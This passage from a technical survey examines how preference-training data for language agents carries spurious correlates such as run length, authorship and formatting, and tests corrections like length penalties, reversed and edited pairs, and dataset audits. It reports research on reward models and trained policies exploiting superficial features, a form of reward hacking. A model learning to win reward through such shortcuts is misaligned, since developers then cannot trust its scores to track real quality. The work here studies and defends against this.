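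The method trains on only 16% of steps. An agent with 8 billion parameters trained this way reached 49.5% on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for research assistants. This was at least 5 percentage points, or about five questions, above every other training method tested, including training on whole-run pairs. The margin was at least as large on a second benchmark of 100 tasks.

The check on each alternative is fairly weak, because one successful continuation is enough to accept it. If replacing the action makes no difference, and the agent has a 30% chance of success from that point either way, then trying five alternatives once each gives a probability of $1-0.7^5=0.83$ that at least one succeeds and an equally good original action is rejected. These errors should partly average out over many pairs, but the difference in authorship does not, because Claude wrote every chosen action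 and the agent wrote every rejected one.

### How methods build smaller pairs

SDPO, a method by Ma and colleagues, trains on segments of dialogues from SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk to each other, for instance to negotiate a price. GPT-4o reads a poor dialogue and picks a turn that could have served the agent's goal better. The agent produces five new continuations from before that turn, and SDPO keeps the best one if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o then selects the part of the better dialogue that accounts for the higher score, usually three turns long. SDPO compares it with a segment of the same length from the worse dialogue. Both segments follow the same history, but the other character's replies can differ after the first turn.

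*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies hierarchical preference learning (HPL) to tasks in which an agent takes actions. GPT-4o divides an expert's run into groups of actions that each serve one purpose, such as finding an object. For each group, the agent starts from the record of the run before that group and produces the same number of actions. The two groups form a pair, with the expert's as the chosen one. HPL estimates the value of both groups from five continuations each and uses the estimates to order the training from short, easy comparisons to long, difficult ones. It also trains on the usual pairs of whole runs and on pairs that begin at a shared step and cover everything after it.

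*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) compares single actions. At a point in an expert's run, the agent proposes four actions. The method discards those equivalent to the expert's action and, of the rest, rejects the one the agent was most likely to take. It never executes the rejected action, so training takes little compute, but an action that differs from the expert's may be just as good. For example, the expert might check for a backup and then list large files. If the agent proposes listing the files first, the method can reject that action even though the order doesn't matter.

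*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model diagnoses its own run, identifies the turn where a problem began, and tries again from that turn with a written hint. The training data omit the hint. The original and new attempts share a beginning, and training updates the model only on the parts that differ.

### Margins over whole-run pairs

SDPO, HPL and Agentic-DPO have each been compared directly with ETO, which trains on whole expert runs and the agent's failures. In the SOTOPIA comparison, however, both dialogues in each ETO pair came from the agent itself. The agents there had 8 billion parameters.

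| Method and test | Whole-run pairs | Smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO, goal score out of 10, talking to itself | 8.29 | 8.56 |
| SDPO, goal score out of 10, talking to GPT-4o | 8.02 | 8.13 |
| HPL, average of three benchmarks, 1.5 billion parameters | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| HPL, the same benchmarks, 7 billion | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| Agentic-DPO, average of three benchmarks, 2 billion | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| Agentic-DPO, the same benchmarks, 4 billion | 64.2 | 68.4 |
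| Agentic-DPO, the same benchmarks, 9 billion | 65.5 | 73.0 |

The smaller units did better in every row. The HPL and Agentic-DPO figures are averages over three repetitions, while the SOTOPIA figures come from a single test. The largest gain was for the 9-billion-parameter agent, and about two-thirds of it comes from one customer-service benchmark. On that benchmark, whole-run training scored 20.9% and Agentic-DPO scored 41.4%. Whole-run training was clearly unstable there, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between repetitions, but the average across benchmarks overstates its disadvantage on the others.

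A shared beginning does not by itself account for these gains. In one SDPO experiment, Ma and colleagues trained on everything after the selected turn instead of on short segments of equal length. The agent scored 8.19 when it talked to itself and 7.97 with GPT-4o, slightly below the scores for whole-run pairs in the table. The whole-run pairs had one advantage, because dialogues sampled from the start tended to be better than those sampled from the middle. The HPL experiments included a method called IPR, which compares the remainders of two runs after a shared step. With the larger model, IPR averaged 63.8 and whole-run pairs averaged 63.5, a difference smaller than the variation between repetitions.

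Equal length seems to have mattered more in SDPO. The researchers varied the number of turns in the two segments:

| Turns in rejected segment | Turns in chosen segment | Goal score, talking to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | training collapsed |

The agent could no longer hold a conversation after training with longer rejected segments. Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to the normalising constant that fails to cancel when lengths differ. A simpler account leads to the same result. With three rejected turns and one chosen turn, lowering the log-probability of every turn by $\delta$ changes the chosen segment's lead by

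$$\beta(-\delta+3\delta)=2\beta\delta$$

The loss can therefore keep falling while the model makes all of its usual replies less likely, both good and bad. When the chosen segments are longer, the model can instead lower the loss by making every turn more likely. This has a limit because no probability can exceed 1, which may be why those agents did not collapse.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a consistent length difference harms an agent. The length difference let training lower the loss without the agent learning which replies were better, but the agent didn't learn to prefer short conversations. In whole-run data, the longer run is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so part of the effect should cancel out.

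Other parts of the methods explain some of the remaining gains. HPL's larger model averaged 67.8 with its easy-to-difficult ordering and 65.3 without it. The 2.5-point difference is about two-thirds the size of the model's 3.8-point advantage over whole-run pairs in the main comparison. Still, removing the group-level pairs hurt performance more than removing either other kind.

In R3L, masking the shared beginning had a small effect. Without it, average reward fell from 0.928 to 0.914 in ALFWorld, from 0.663 to 0.649 in WebShop and from 0.385 to 0.378 in ScienceWorld. Removing the extra weight on successful runs reduced the ALFWorld score further, to 0.881, and ordinary GRPO scored 0.720. Masking would change nothing in DPO, where identical beginnings already cancel, but in R3L the original and the retry can receive different weights, so their shared beginning doesn't fully cancel.

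### The origin of a 6.5-point difference

In *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a web agent trained with the method of that name succeeded on 78.6% of tasks in C-WebShop, and one trained with DPO succeeded on 72.1%. Both agents learned from step-level labels, so the result doesn't compare training on whole runs with training on smaller units. The paper attributes the gain to TGPO's finer rewards and to the extra weight it gives decisions where the available actions differ most in reward. C-WebShop has only 50 tasks, so the difference of 6.5 percentage points is about three tasks.

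A different comparison in the paper comes closer to the question. TGPO merges several runs at the same task into a tree, so that identical web pages become one point with several possible actions. Before merging, labels taken from whole runs contradicted one another for 38.7% of the data on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, and for 27.0% on C-WebShop. For example, clicking a button to sort products was labelled good in a run that succeeded and bad in one that later failed. The researchers trained agents with KTO on the original labels and on labels from the tree:

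| Test | KTO, whole-run labels | KTO, tree labels |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, success | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web, redundant steps | 2.90 | 2.42 |
| C-WebShop, success | 72.9% | 77.6% |
| C-WebShop, redundant steps | 1.40 | 1.08 |

These agents scored 4.7 to 7.3 points lower when trained with whole-run labels than with tree labels. However, KTO doesn't use pairs, so this difference doesn't measure how much whole-run pairs lower scores.

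The tree labels also deliberately favor short runs. One part of the reward is the smallest possible number of steps to the goal divided by the total number of steps on the agent's path, multiplied by a factor between 2 and 5. If the shortest path has 6 steps and a useful check adds one, the ratio falls from 1 to 6/7, which lowers the reward by between 0.29 and 0.71 points. If the agent opens a page to inspect it and then returns to the same screen, TGPO can also treat the return as a loop and subtract 1 point. Training on its step labels could therefore produce a preference for fewer actions directly, where whole-run labels might do so only indirectly. The reduction in redundant steps is partly a result of this design.

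### What a shared beginning leaves in the pair

Two actions taken from the same point in a run have the same task, history and number of previous steps, so differences in how the runs began can't explain the preference label. If the comparison stops early, the extra steps a run takes after stalling can't explain it either. But the two actions can still differ in wording, authorship and type.

In the disk-space task, a step pair might rank checking for a backup above deleting files. That teaches the intended habit, but it fits the rule "read instead of delete" equally well. If every pair is like this, the agent may keep checking and never free any space. The training data also need pairs from after the check, where deleting an unneeded file is the better action. A whole successful run includes both the check and the deletion, though its label doesn't separate them.

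Authorship still correlates with preference in HPL and Agentic-DPO because the expert supplies every chosen group or action. SDPO offers some evidence about the effect of authorship. Ma and colleagues replaced the agent's own improved dialogues with higher-scoring ones by GPT-4-turbo, but the agent trained on them reached a goal score of 8.11 when talking to itself, compared with 8.42 for an agent trained on its own dialogues. The agent also assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's chosen segments than to the rejected ones. A difference in style could explain the lower probability, but so could behaviour that is hard for the agent to imitate.

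Chen and Yuille tested formatting directly. The same tool call can be written in several formats, and a tool can have different names. Agentic-DPO therefore rewrites both actions in a pair in the same way and varies the format during training. To see what this contributed, the researchers trained agents without the rewrites and tested them on standard tasks and on altered versions:

| Model and training | Standard tasks | Altered tasks | Gap |
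|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with rewrites | 90.9% | 85.5% | 5.4 |
| Qwen, without rewrites | 88.0% | 76.6% | 11.4 |
| Gemma, with rewrites | 76.5% | 72.8% | 3.7 |
| Gemma, without rewrites | 74.4% | 64.0% | 10.4 |

The agents trained without rewrites had become more dependent on the surface form of the task, even though each pair started from a shared state and compared a single action. Their accuracy on standard tasks barely showed this. On altered tasks, the Qwen agent also did worse than one trained on whole-run pairs, which scored 81.3%. The preference pairs may not have caused the dependence, because the rewrites are also part of the imitation stage that precedes the pairs. A Gemma agent trained only by imitation, without rewrites, had a gap of 15.3 points.

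Labels derived from run outcomes can also misjudge a single step when later decisions affect the result. In *BLPO* (2026), a shopping agent initially received negative credit for a necessary step, selecting the blanket size the user had asked for. So did an agent that picked up an object it needed for a household task. Evidence from similar actions in other tasks turned the credit positive in both cases. Despite such errors, step-level credit can be valuable in reinforcement learning. In *PTGPO* (2026), an agent that received credit at states shared by several runs succeeded on 92.6% of ALFWorld tasks, 19.8 points more than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

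Cutting a comparison short creates the opposite problem, because the benefit of a careful step may only appear later. HPL therefore continues each group of actions to the end of the task five times. Agentic-DPO assumes the expert was right, and it trains only at points that occur in expert runs, so an agent that makes a mistake the expert never made may reach a situation that no pair covers.

The amount of training also differs. An expert run of ten steps gives ETO one pair but can give a step-level method ten. HPL adds group and step pairs to the whole-run pairs, and its extra continuations provide information about the environment that ETO's training lacks. Some of HPL's advantage could come from more data or updates. SDPO's comparison of segments with complete remainders is better controlled because both versions use the same dialogues.

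These experiments mainly measured task success or conversation quality. Ma and colleagues also examined length and found that SDPO, ETO, DMPO and single-turn DPO all made the agent produce more text than imitation alone. They then ended conversations once the SDPO agent had taken 10 turns, to make the amounts of text similar, and it still outperformed the other multi-turn methods. Extra text therefore doesn't explain its whole advantage. The check doesn't show whether either kind of pair had taught a preference for length. None of the experiments put a known correlate into both whole-run and step pairs and then reversed it in testing. The format test by Chen and Yuille comes closest, and it found a shortcut in the smaller units.

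## Tests of corrections to the loss and to the pairs

Comparing shorter parts of runs removes some correlates and leaves others, so developers also try to correct for particular features directly. They can change the loss, or change which pairs the model trains on and what the runs in them contain. Most tests of these corrections used chat models, where the usual problem is that answers get too long.

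### Length corrections from chat models

A small length difference between preferred and rejected answers can make a model's answers much longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied two collections of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7 in dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in summaries. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

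Their correction subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ for every token from the score that the model should maximise. If one repeats the derivation of DPO with this penalty, the loss for a pair of runs becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha\,(|\tau^{w}|-|\tau^{l}|)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen run's lead under ordinary DPO and $|\tau|$ is the length of a run. If the chosen run is longer, the extra term is positive, the loss starts lower and the pair has less influence on the model. If the chosen run is shorter, the pair has more influence.

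The penalty let a model move further from its reference copy without becoming wordy. Park and colleagues compared penalised models with ordinary DPO models trained with a larger $\beta$, which kept their answers to the same average length. GPT-4 preferred the penalised models' answers more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. At equal $\beta$, the penalty shortened answers without significantly changing the win rate.

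Two later methods change how much each token counts. Lu and colleagues randomly sample as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and use only those in the comparison. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep every token but multiply the log-probabilities of tokens past the shorter answer's length by a number between 0 and 1. Their models wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. Their explanation for the length problem is less convincing. They argue that DPO's gradient with respect to an answer's probability grows as that probability shrinks, which favours long answers. But training adjusts the model's weights, and a weight's effect on a probability shrinks in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

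The test by Lu and colleagues that matters most for agents used pairs in which the better answer was always shorter. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from one collection, one with only longer chosen answers and one with only shorter ones, and trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each. These are its average scores on five benchmarks:

| Training pairs | DPO | With token sampling |
|---|---|---|
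| Chosen answer always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 |

The model scored 49.69 before this training, so DPO on the "shorter" pairs did serious damage. The model's score on an instruction-following test also fell, from 37.2 to 6.0. This resembles the collapse that Ma and colleagues saw when rejected dialogue segments were longer than chosen ones. Token sampling prevented the damage but did not improve the model.

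### A penalty with the wrong sign

The length penalty of Park and colleagues is designed for labels that favour long answers, but in the first disk-space pair the chosen run is shorter. If the labels already act like a reward of $c=-0.1$ per step, a penalty of $\alpha=0.1$ doubles the effect to $-0.2$. In the second pair, where the careful run is 16 steps longer, length alone would then give it a probability of $\sigma(-3.2)=0.04$, down from 0.17. The correct setting would be $\alpha=c=-0.1$, which is a bonus for length.

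A developer therefore has to know the sign of the correlate before choosing a penalty, and in agent data the sign changes with the source of the pairs. When a data set combines sources with opposite signs, no single value of $\alpha$ is right for all of it. DMPO's normalisation does not require choosing a sign, but long runs still have more total weight.

The methods that drop or discount tokens don't require the developer to choose a sign either, but they can lose evidence of the agent's mistakes. Suppose a developer applies token sampling to whole actions and draws 12 of the 30 in the rejected run. If 3 of the 30 are mistakes, about a fifth of such samples will contain none of them. Discounting everything after the twelfth action would keep many early wrong turns of the kind that the restart experiments found, but it could give almost no weight to late mistakes, such as a careless deletion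 at step 25.

### Suppressing one bias can change another

Even a length correction with the right sign may leave the model relying on another spurious feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that penalizing one feature doesn't remove the pressure to score well, so training can shift to other features that the reward model also overvalues.

They trained a chat model with 3 billion parameters by GRPO, using an existing reward model and subtracting $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens of the answer. They trained four times with each of three values of $\lambda$. Then they asked the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and factual questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the models wrote an answer and a probability that it was right.

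| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this drop. Training without the penalty caused no such drop, so the penalty was responsible. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

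The evidence that training shifted to favouring confidence in particular is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model scored confident answers higher in this experiment. They argue that it probably did, because other work has found that reward models penalise hedging, and hedging takes words. The penalty may also have damaged the answers directly. Another bias they measured, the tendency to give in when a user objects, did not change significantly.

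They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can separate a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward is known for every item. Their proof uses three features, which for agents could be brevity, a second spurious feature such as terse wording, and true quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes brevity from the sum. In the test set the features are unrelated, so the correction always looks the same there. What happens in training depends on how the features go together in the starting model's own output. With all features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, true quality changes by

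$$\Delta J=-\rho/\beta$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between brevity and quality in that output. If an agent's short runs are mostly careless, $\rho$ is negative and the correction helps. If its short runs are mostly the ones that didn't get stuck, $\rho$ is positive and the same correction does harm.

The second spurious feature obeys the same formula with its own correlation. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in it, even a decrease, as a sign that the bias has moved. In their proof's example of substitution, the second feature falls along with the first. Their category therefore includes corrections that reduce both biases but also lower quality, which isn't what "substitution" suggests.

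A further experiment on how to measure length bias applied two published corrections to five reward models and had each model choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The first correction fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. This reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones that compete, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The corrected models' choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected models' choices. The second correction removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal representation. It did better for four of the models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but the win rate for the fifth was 46.2%.

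For agent pairs, too, the correlation to correct is the one among runs of the same task. In the coding logs, it had the opposite sign to the correlation pooled across tasks.

### Style that remains after length control

When the chosen and rejected runs come from different models, each model's habits can give away the label whatever the lengths are. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied chat data in which a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one every rejected answer. Take a habit such as using bullet points, which the first model shows in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the second in a share $p_r$. Guessing the label from this habit alone, with ties broken at random, is right with probability

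$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

More pairs from the same two models leave this number unchanged.

They generated such data with several pairs of models and trained on them with a version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length. The chosen answer was longer in 81% to 87% of pairs from Qwen and Gemma models, but in only 48% of pairs from OLMo 2 models of 7 and 1 billion parameters, where the median length difference was zero. A classifier given no information about length could still tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems by formatting, such as bold type and hash marks. Its AUROC was 83% on one data set and 100% on another (50% is chance), and one of the two data sets came from OLMo 2 models with almost no length difference.

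Training on these fixed pairs also worked poorly. Averaged over four benchmarks, a small OLMo model gained 4.8 points from the original data, which used many models and a judge, but lost 0.1 points with fixed pairs. Style may not account for the whole gap, because the original data also had better labels. To test the effect of variety alone, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and labelled them by each model's general ability, without a judge. Compared with fixed pairs, this raised the average gain for three of the four trained models, from 0.55 to 1.45 points, from 0.82 to 2.00 and from 0.15 to 0.54. All of these results were well below those with the original data.

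Agent data often have the same design, with an expert model's run as the chosen one and the learner's run as the rejected one. Suppose the expert writes out a plan before acting in 90% of its runs and the learner does so in 30%. The plan then predicts the label with 80% accuracy, even if every pair has runs of equal length. If the expert's run is chosen in only a share $s$ of the pairs, and the labels otherwise take no account of plans, the accuracy becomes

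$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|2s-1|\times0.6$$

which is 68% for $s=0.8$ and 50% for $s=0.5$. A developer can lower $s$ by keeping the pairs in which the learner did better, which *FinTrace* discards. When the expert almost always does better, the alternatives are to draw both runs from one agent or to have one model rewrite the text of both.

### Matching, editing and reversing pairs

A developer can change the pair data to separate a correlate from the intended distinction by matching runs, editing them, or collecting pairs in which choosing by the correlate would pick the wrong run.

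Runs in a pair already share a task. Matching also requires them to have the same outcome and nearly the same length. For the disk-space task, both runs would free the space in about 15 steps, and only one would check for a backup. Matching on outcome can make more tasks usable. Tasks on which an agent always succeeds or always fails yield no pairs labelled by success, but they can yield pairs labelled by how carefully the agent worked, if someone can judge this. Length is harder to match, and Plan-RewardBench balances it only on average over groups of pairs.

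The developer can make the worse run of a pair by editing a good run, changing only the intended distinction. Deleting the backup check would make the worse run a step shorter, so it is better to replace the check with a harmless lookup. The developer then has to replay the remaining actions, since some replies may change.

In a reversed pair, the better run has the feature that usually goes with rejection. If most chosen runs are short, a reversed pair has a long chosen run and a short rejected one. Unlike matched pairs, reversed pairs directly penalize the model during training for relying on the feature.

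### Adding pairs in which the careful run is longer

The disk-space task shows how large the effect of reversed pairs can be. As before, the first pair has the feature difference $(1,-18)$, for one more check and 18 fewer steps, and the second has $(1,16)$. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of both pairs, and the careful run is always chosen. Gradient descent starts from zero and takes small steps until the model gives the chosen runs a probability of about 95%.

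| Training pairs | Weight on checking | Weight per step | Careful 40-step run beats careless 10-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful run always shorter | 0.009 | −0.163 | 1% |
| Equal numbers of both kinds | 2.94 | −0.004 | 94% |

The step penalty nearly disappears, and almost all of the lead now comes from checking. A small penalty remains because the two differences, 18 and 16 steps, don't quite cancel. With eight pairs of the first kind for every nine of the second, they would cancel exactly ($8\times18=9\times16$), and the weight per step would stay at zero throughout training.

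Learning takes much longer, however. With only the first kind of pair, every update increases the lead through the large difference in steps. With both kinds, the lead has to come from the single check, and reaching the same confidence takes about 325 times as much training at the same step size. If training stops when the first model would have reached 95%, the second gives the careful run a probability of 54% in the first pair and 48% in the second, so it has lost the shortcut but barely begun to learn the habit. The factor of 325 depends on counting length in single steps and would be about 4 if the developers counted in tens. Still, a developer who adds reversed pairs should expect the training loss to fall more slowly, which isn't a sign that the new pairs are bad.

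This example also shows a small case of bias substitution. In the first pair, only the careful run succeeds, while in the second both runs do. With success as a third feature, the differences are $(1,-18,1)$ and $(1,16,0)$. Before the reversed pairs are added, success has a weight of about 0.009, the same as checking. Afterwards, both weights are far larger, and success has nearly half the weight of checking. The reversed pairs have made length useless, so the model uses success, which matches the label in half the pairs and is tied in the rest. To prevent this, the developers also need pairs in which a careful run fails and a careless one succeeds.

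### Experiments with edited pairs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested reversed pairs on reward models for chat. They first looked for features that a reward model rewards without good reason, such as padding, prestigious wording and an assertive tone. GPT-4o then added one of these features to the rejected answer of an existing pair and left the chosen answer unchanged. The researchers kept the pair if the chosen answer was still better in substance, and trained the reward model further on the pairs they kept. As a control, they trained it on the same number of ordinary pairs.

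| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Both benchmarks measure resistance to superficial features. Reversed pairs did best in every row, but ordinary pairs produced at least 60% of the gain on RewardHackBench. Without the ordinary pairs as a control, much of the effect of extra data would have been attributed to the reversals. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, reversed pairs did better than ordinary ones for two reward models and worse for Skywork, and each difference was about a point or less.

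Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to decide how much each pair should count. Before training, simple rules produce versions of the chosen answer with different formatting, wording or tone and the same content. During training, the reward model scores these versions against the rejected answer. A pair gets a high sensitivity score $s$ if the edits change the chosen answer's lead a lot or make it lose. Its weight in the loss is

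$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

so a pair whose ranking depends on surface features counts for less. The edited versions never serve as training examples themselves.

The main test was RM-Bench, whose hard pairs give the worse answer the more attractive style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Random guessing scores 50%, so the smaller model stopped preferring the worse answer but did not learn to recognise the better one. When the researchers computed the scores only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet formed the shortcuts that the edits are meant to detect.

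Reweighting of this kind needs some pairs without the shortcut. If every disk-space pair has the difference $(1,-18)$, smaller weights slow training but leave length with the same 99.7% share of the lead. The published tests also cover only single text answers, and the edits apply only to the chosen answer. For agents, a similar probe could add a redundant lookup to the chosen run and measure how much its score changes.

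Only one of these methods edits whole runs, and the runs come from simulated robots. In *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), language and vision models label pairs of robot runs. When the preference is clear, a language model picks a step that seems to have decided it and makes a small change there, such as a delay in closing the gripper. It may also smooth the two or three steps on either side. If a model judge confirms that the edited run is worse, it becomes the rejected half of a new pair. An extra loss term tells the reward model where the difference lies:

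$$\sum_t H_t\log\big(1+e^{\,r(\tilde s_t)-r(s_t)}\big)+\sum_t(1-H_t)\,\big(r(s_t)-r(\tilde s_t)\big)^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the original state at step $t$, $\tilde s_t$ is the edited state, and $H_t$ is 1 at edited steps and 0 elsewhere. The first sum gives the original state a higher reward at edited steps, and the second keeps the two rewards equal at the other steps.

On eight tasks, the full method outperformed every other method that relied on model labels. On two of them, sweeping an object into a hole and inserting a peg, it also beat training with labels from the benchmarks' own reward functions. The full method includes other improvements, such as better labels, so the ablations are better evidence of what the edits contribute. On the two tasks with ablations, removing either the edited runs or the extra loss clearly lowered final success. Without the extra loss, the edited runs helped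 much less. The experiments contained no planted correlate, so they show better credit assignment but don't show that the method removes a known shortcut.

The second sum would need care with language agents. A robot's unedited steps are identical in both runs, so a reward that depends only on the current state scores them equally. A language agent's state contains the whole record, so every step after a missing backup check differs from its counterpart in the other run. Deleting a file is reasonable after the check and reckless without it, but the second sum would push the reward model to score both deletions the same, so the developers would have to mark the deletion as edited too.

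### What these corrections cost

Matching runs by length discards data and makes the remaining runs less typical. If careful runs take 15 to 25 steps and careless ones take 4 to 18, only runs of 15 to 18 steps can match, which are the shortest careful runs and the longest careless ones. The long careless runs may contain wasted steps, and the model can then learn to avoid waste instead of learning to check.

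Edited runs can be unnatural. *PRIMT* edits part of a robot's run and leaves the rest almost unchanged, although an edit such as a delayed grip could alter everything that follows. If a model edits only the rejected runs, its phrasing becomes a new correlate of rejection, so it should also make neutral edits to the chosen runs. Using a smaller language model for generation reduced *PRIMT*'s costs by 94%, but performance fell by 16% to 26%.

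Corrections can also remove something the developers wanted. Lamparth and colleagues discuss recent reward models whose developers had curated the data to control length. The models came to favour shorter answers and became less likely to rank a correct long solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect short one. For agents that should be efficient, matching every pair on length removes the training signal for efficiency, and matching every pair on outcome removes the signal for finishing the task. A developer who wants both care and success needs some pairs that teach each.

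### Auditing a set of pairs

A developer can look for these problems before training anything:

1. Write down the intended distinction, and list any other features that should count, such as efficiency between equally good runs.
2. For every pair, compute the chosen run's length, number of tool calls, words per step and outcome, minus the rejected run's. Keep the sources of labels and runs separate, since opposite correlates can cancel in the total.
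3. Predict the label from each feature alone. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen run has more of the feature, plus half the ties. If this is below 50%, subtract it from 100% and reverse the rule.
4. Fit a simple classifier to all four features together and test it on tasks it hasn't seen. Fit another to formatting and common phrases, because the four features can miss an author's style.
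5. Build test pairs in which each feature favours the worse run, and have people confirm the labels.

The third step needs enough pairs to distinguish a predictive feature from chance. With 1,000 pairs, an uninformative feature will usually score within 3 percentage points of 50%, and with 100 pairs, within 10 points. A high score doesn't always mean a fault, because if the label is supposed to favor successful runs, a run's outcome should predict it.

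For the disk-space task, the last step could use these pairs:

| If chosen runs usually | Careful run in the test pair | Careless run in the test pair |
|---|---|---|
| are shorter | frees the space in 20 steps | frees the space in 4 |
| make fewer tool calls | makes more calls in the same number of steps | replaces some calls with written reasoning |
| contain less text per step | explains each step at length | explains little, with equal steps and calls |
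| succeed | finds no backup and stops to ask | deletes the files and frees the space |

Comparing the trained reward model's accuracy on ordinary and reversed pairs then shows whether it learned a shortcut. Suppose the shorter run is better in 800 of 1,000 test pairs, and the model is right on 95% of those and 40% of the 200 reversed pairs. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but it does worse than chance when the better run is longer. About 400 reversed pairs per feature would be enough to measure the accuracy on them to within 5 points.

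If the pairs train an agent, the same comparison has to include the agent's own runs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring several features before and after a correction, with at least two different starting models. For agents, these features would include the number of steps and tool calls, words per step, success rate, and how often the agent checks for a backup on tasks where checking makes the run longer.
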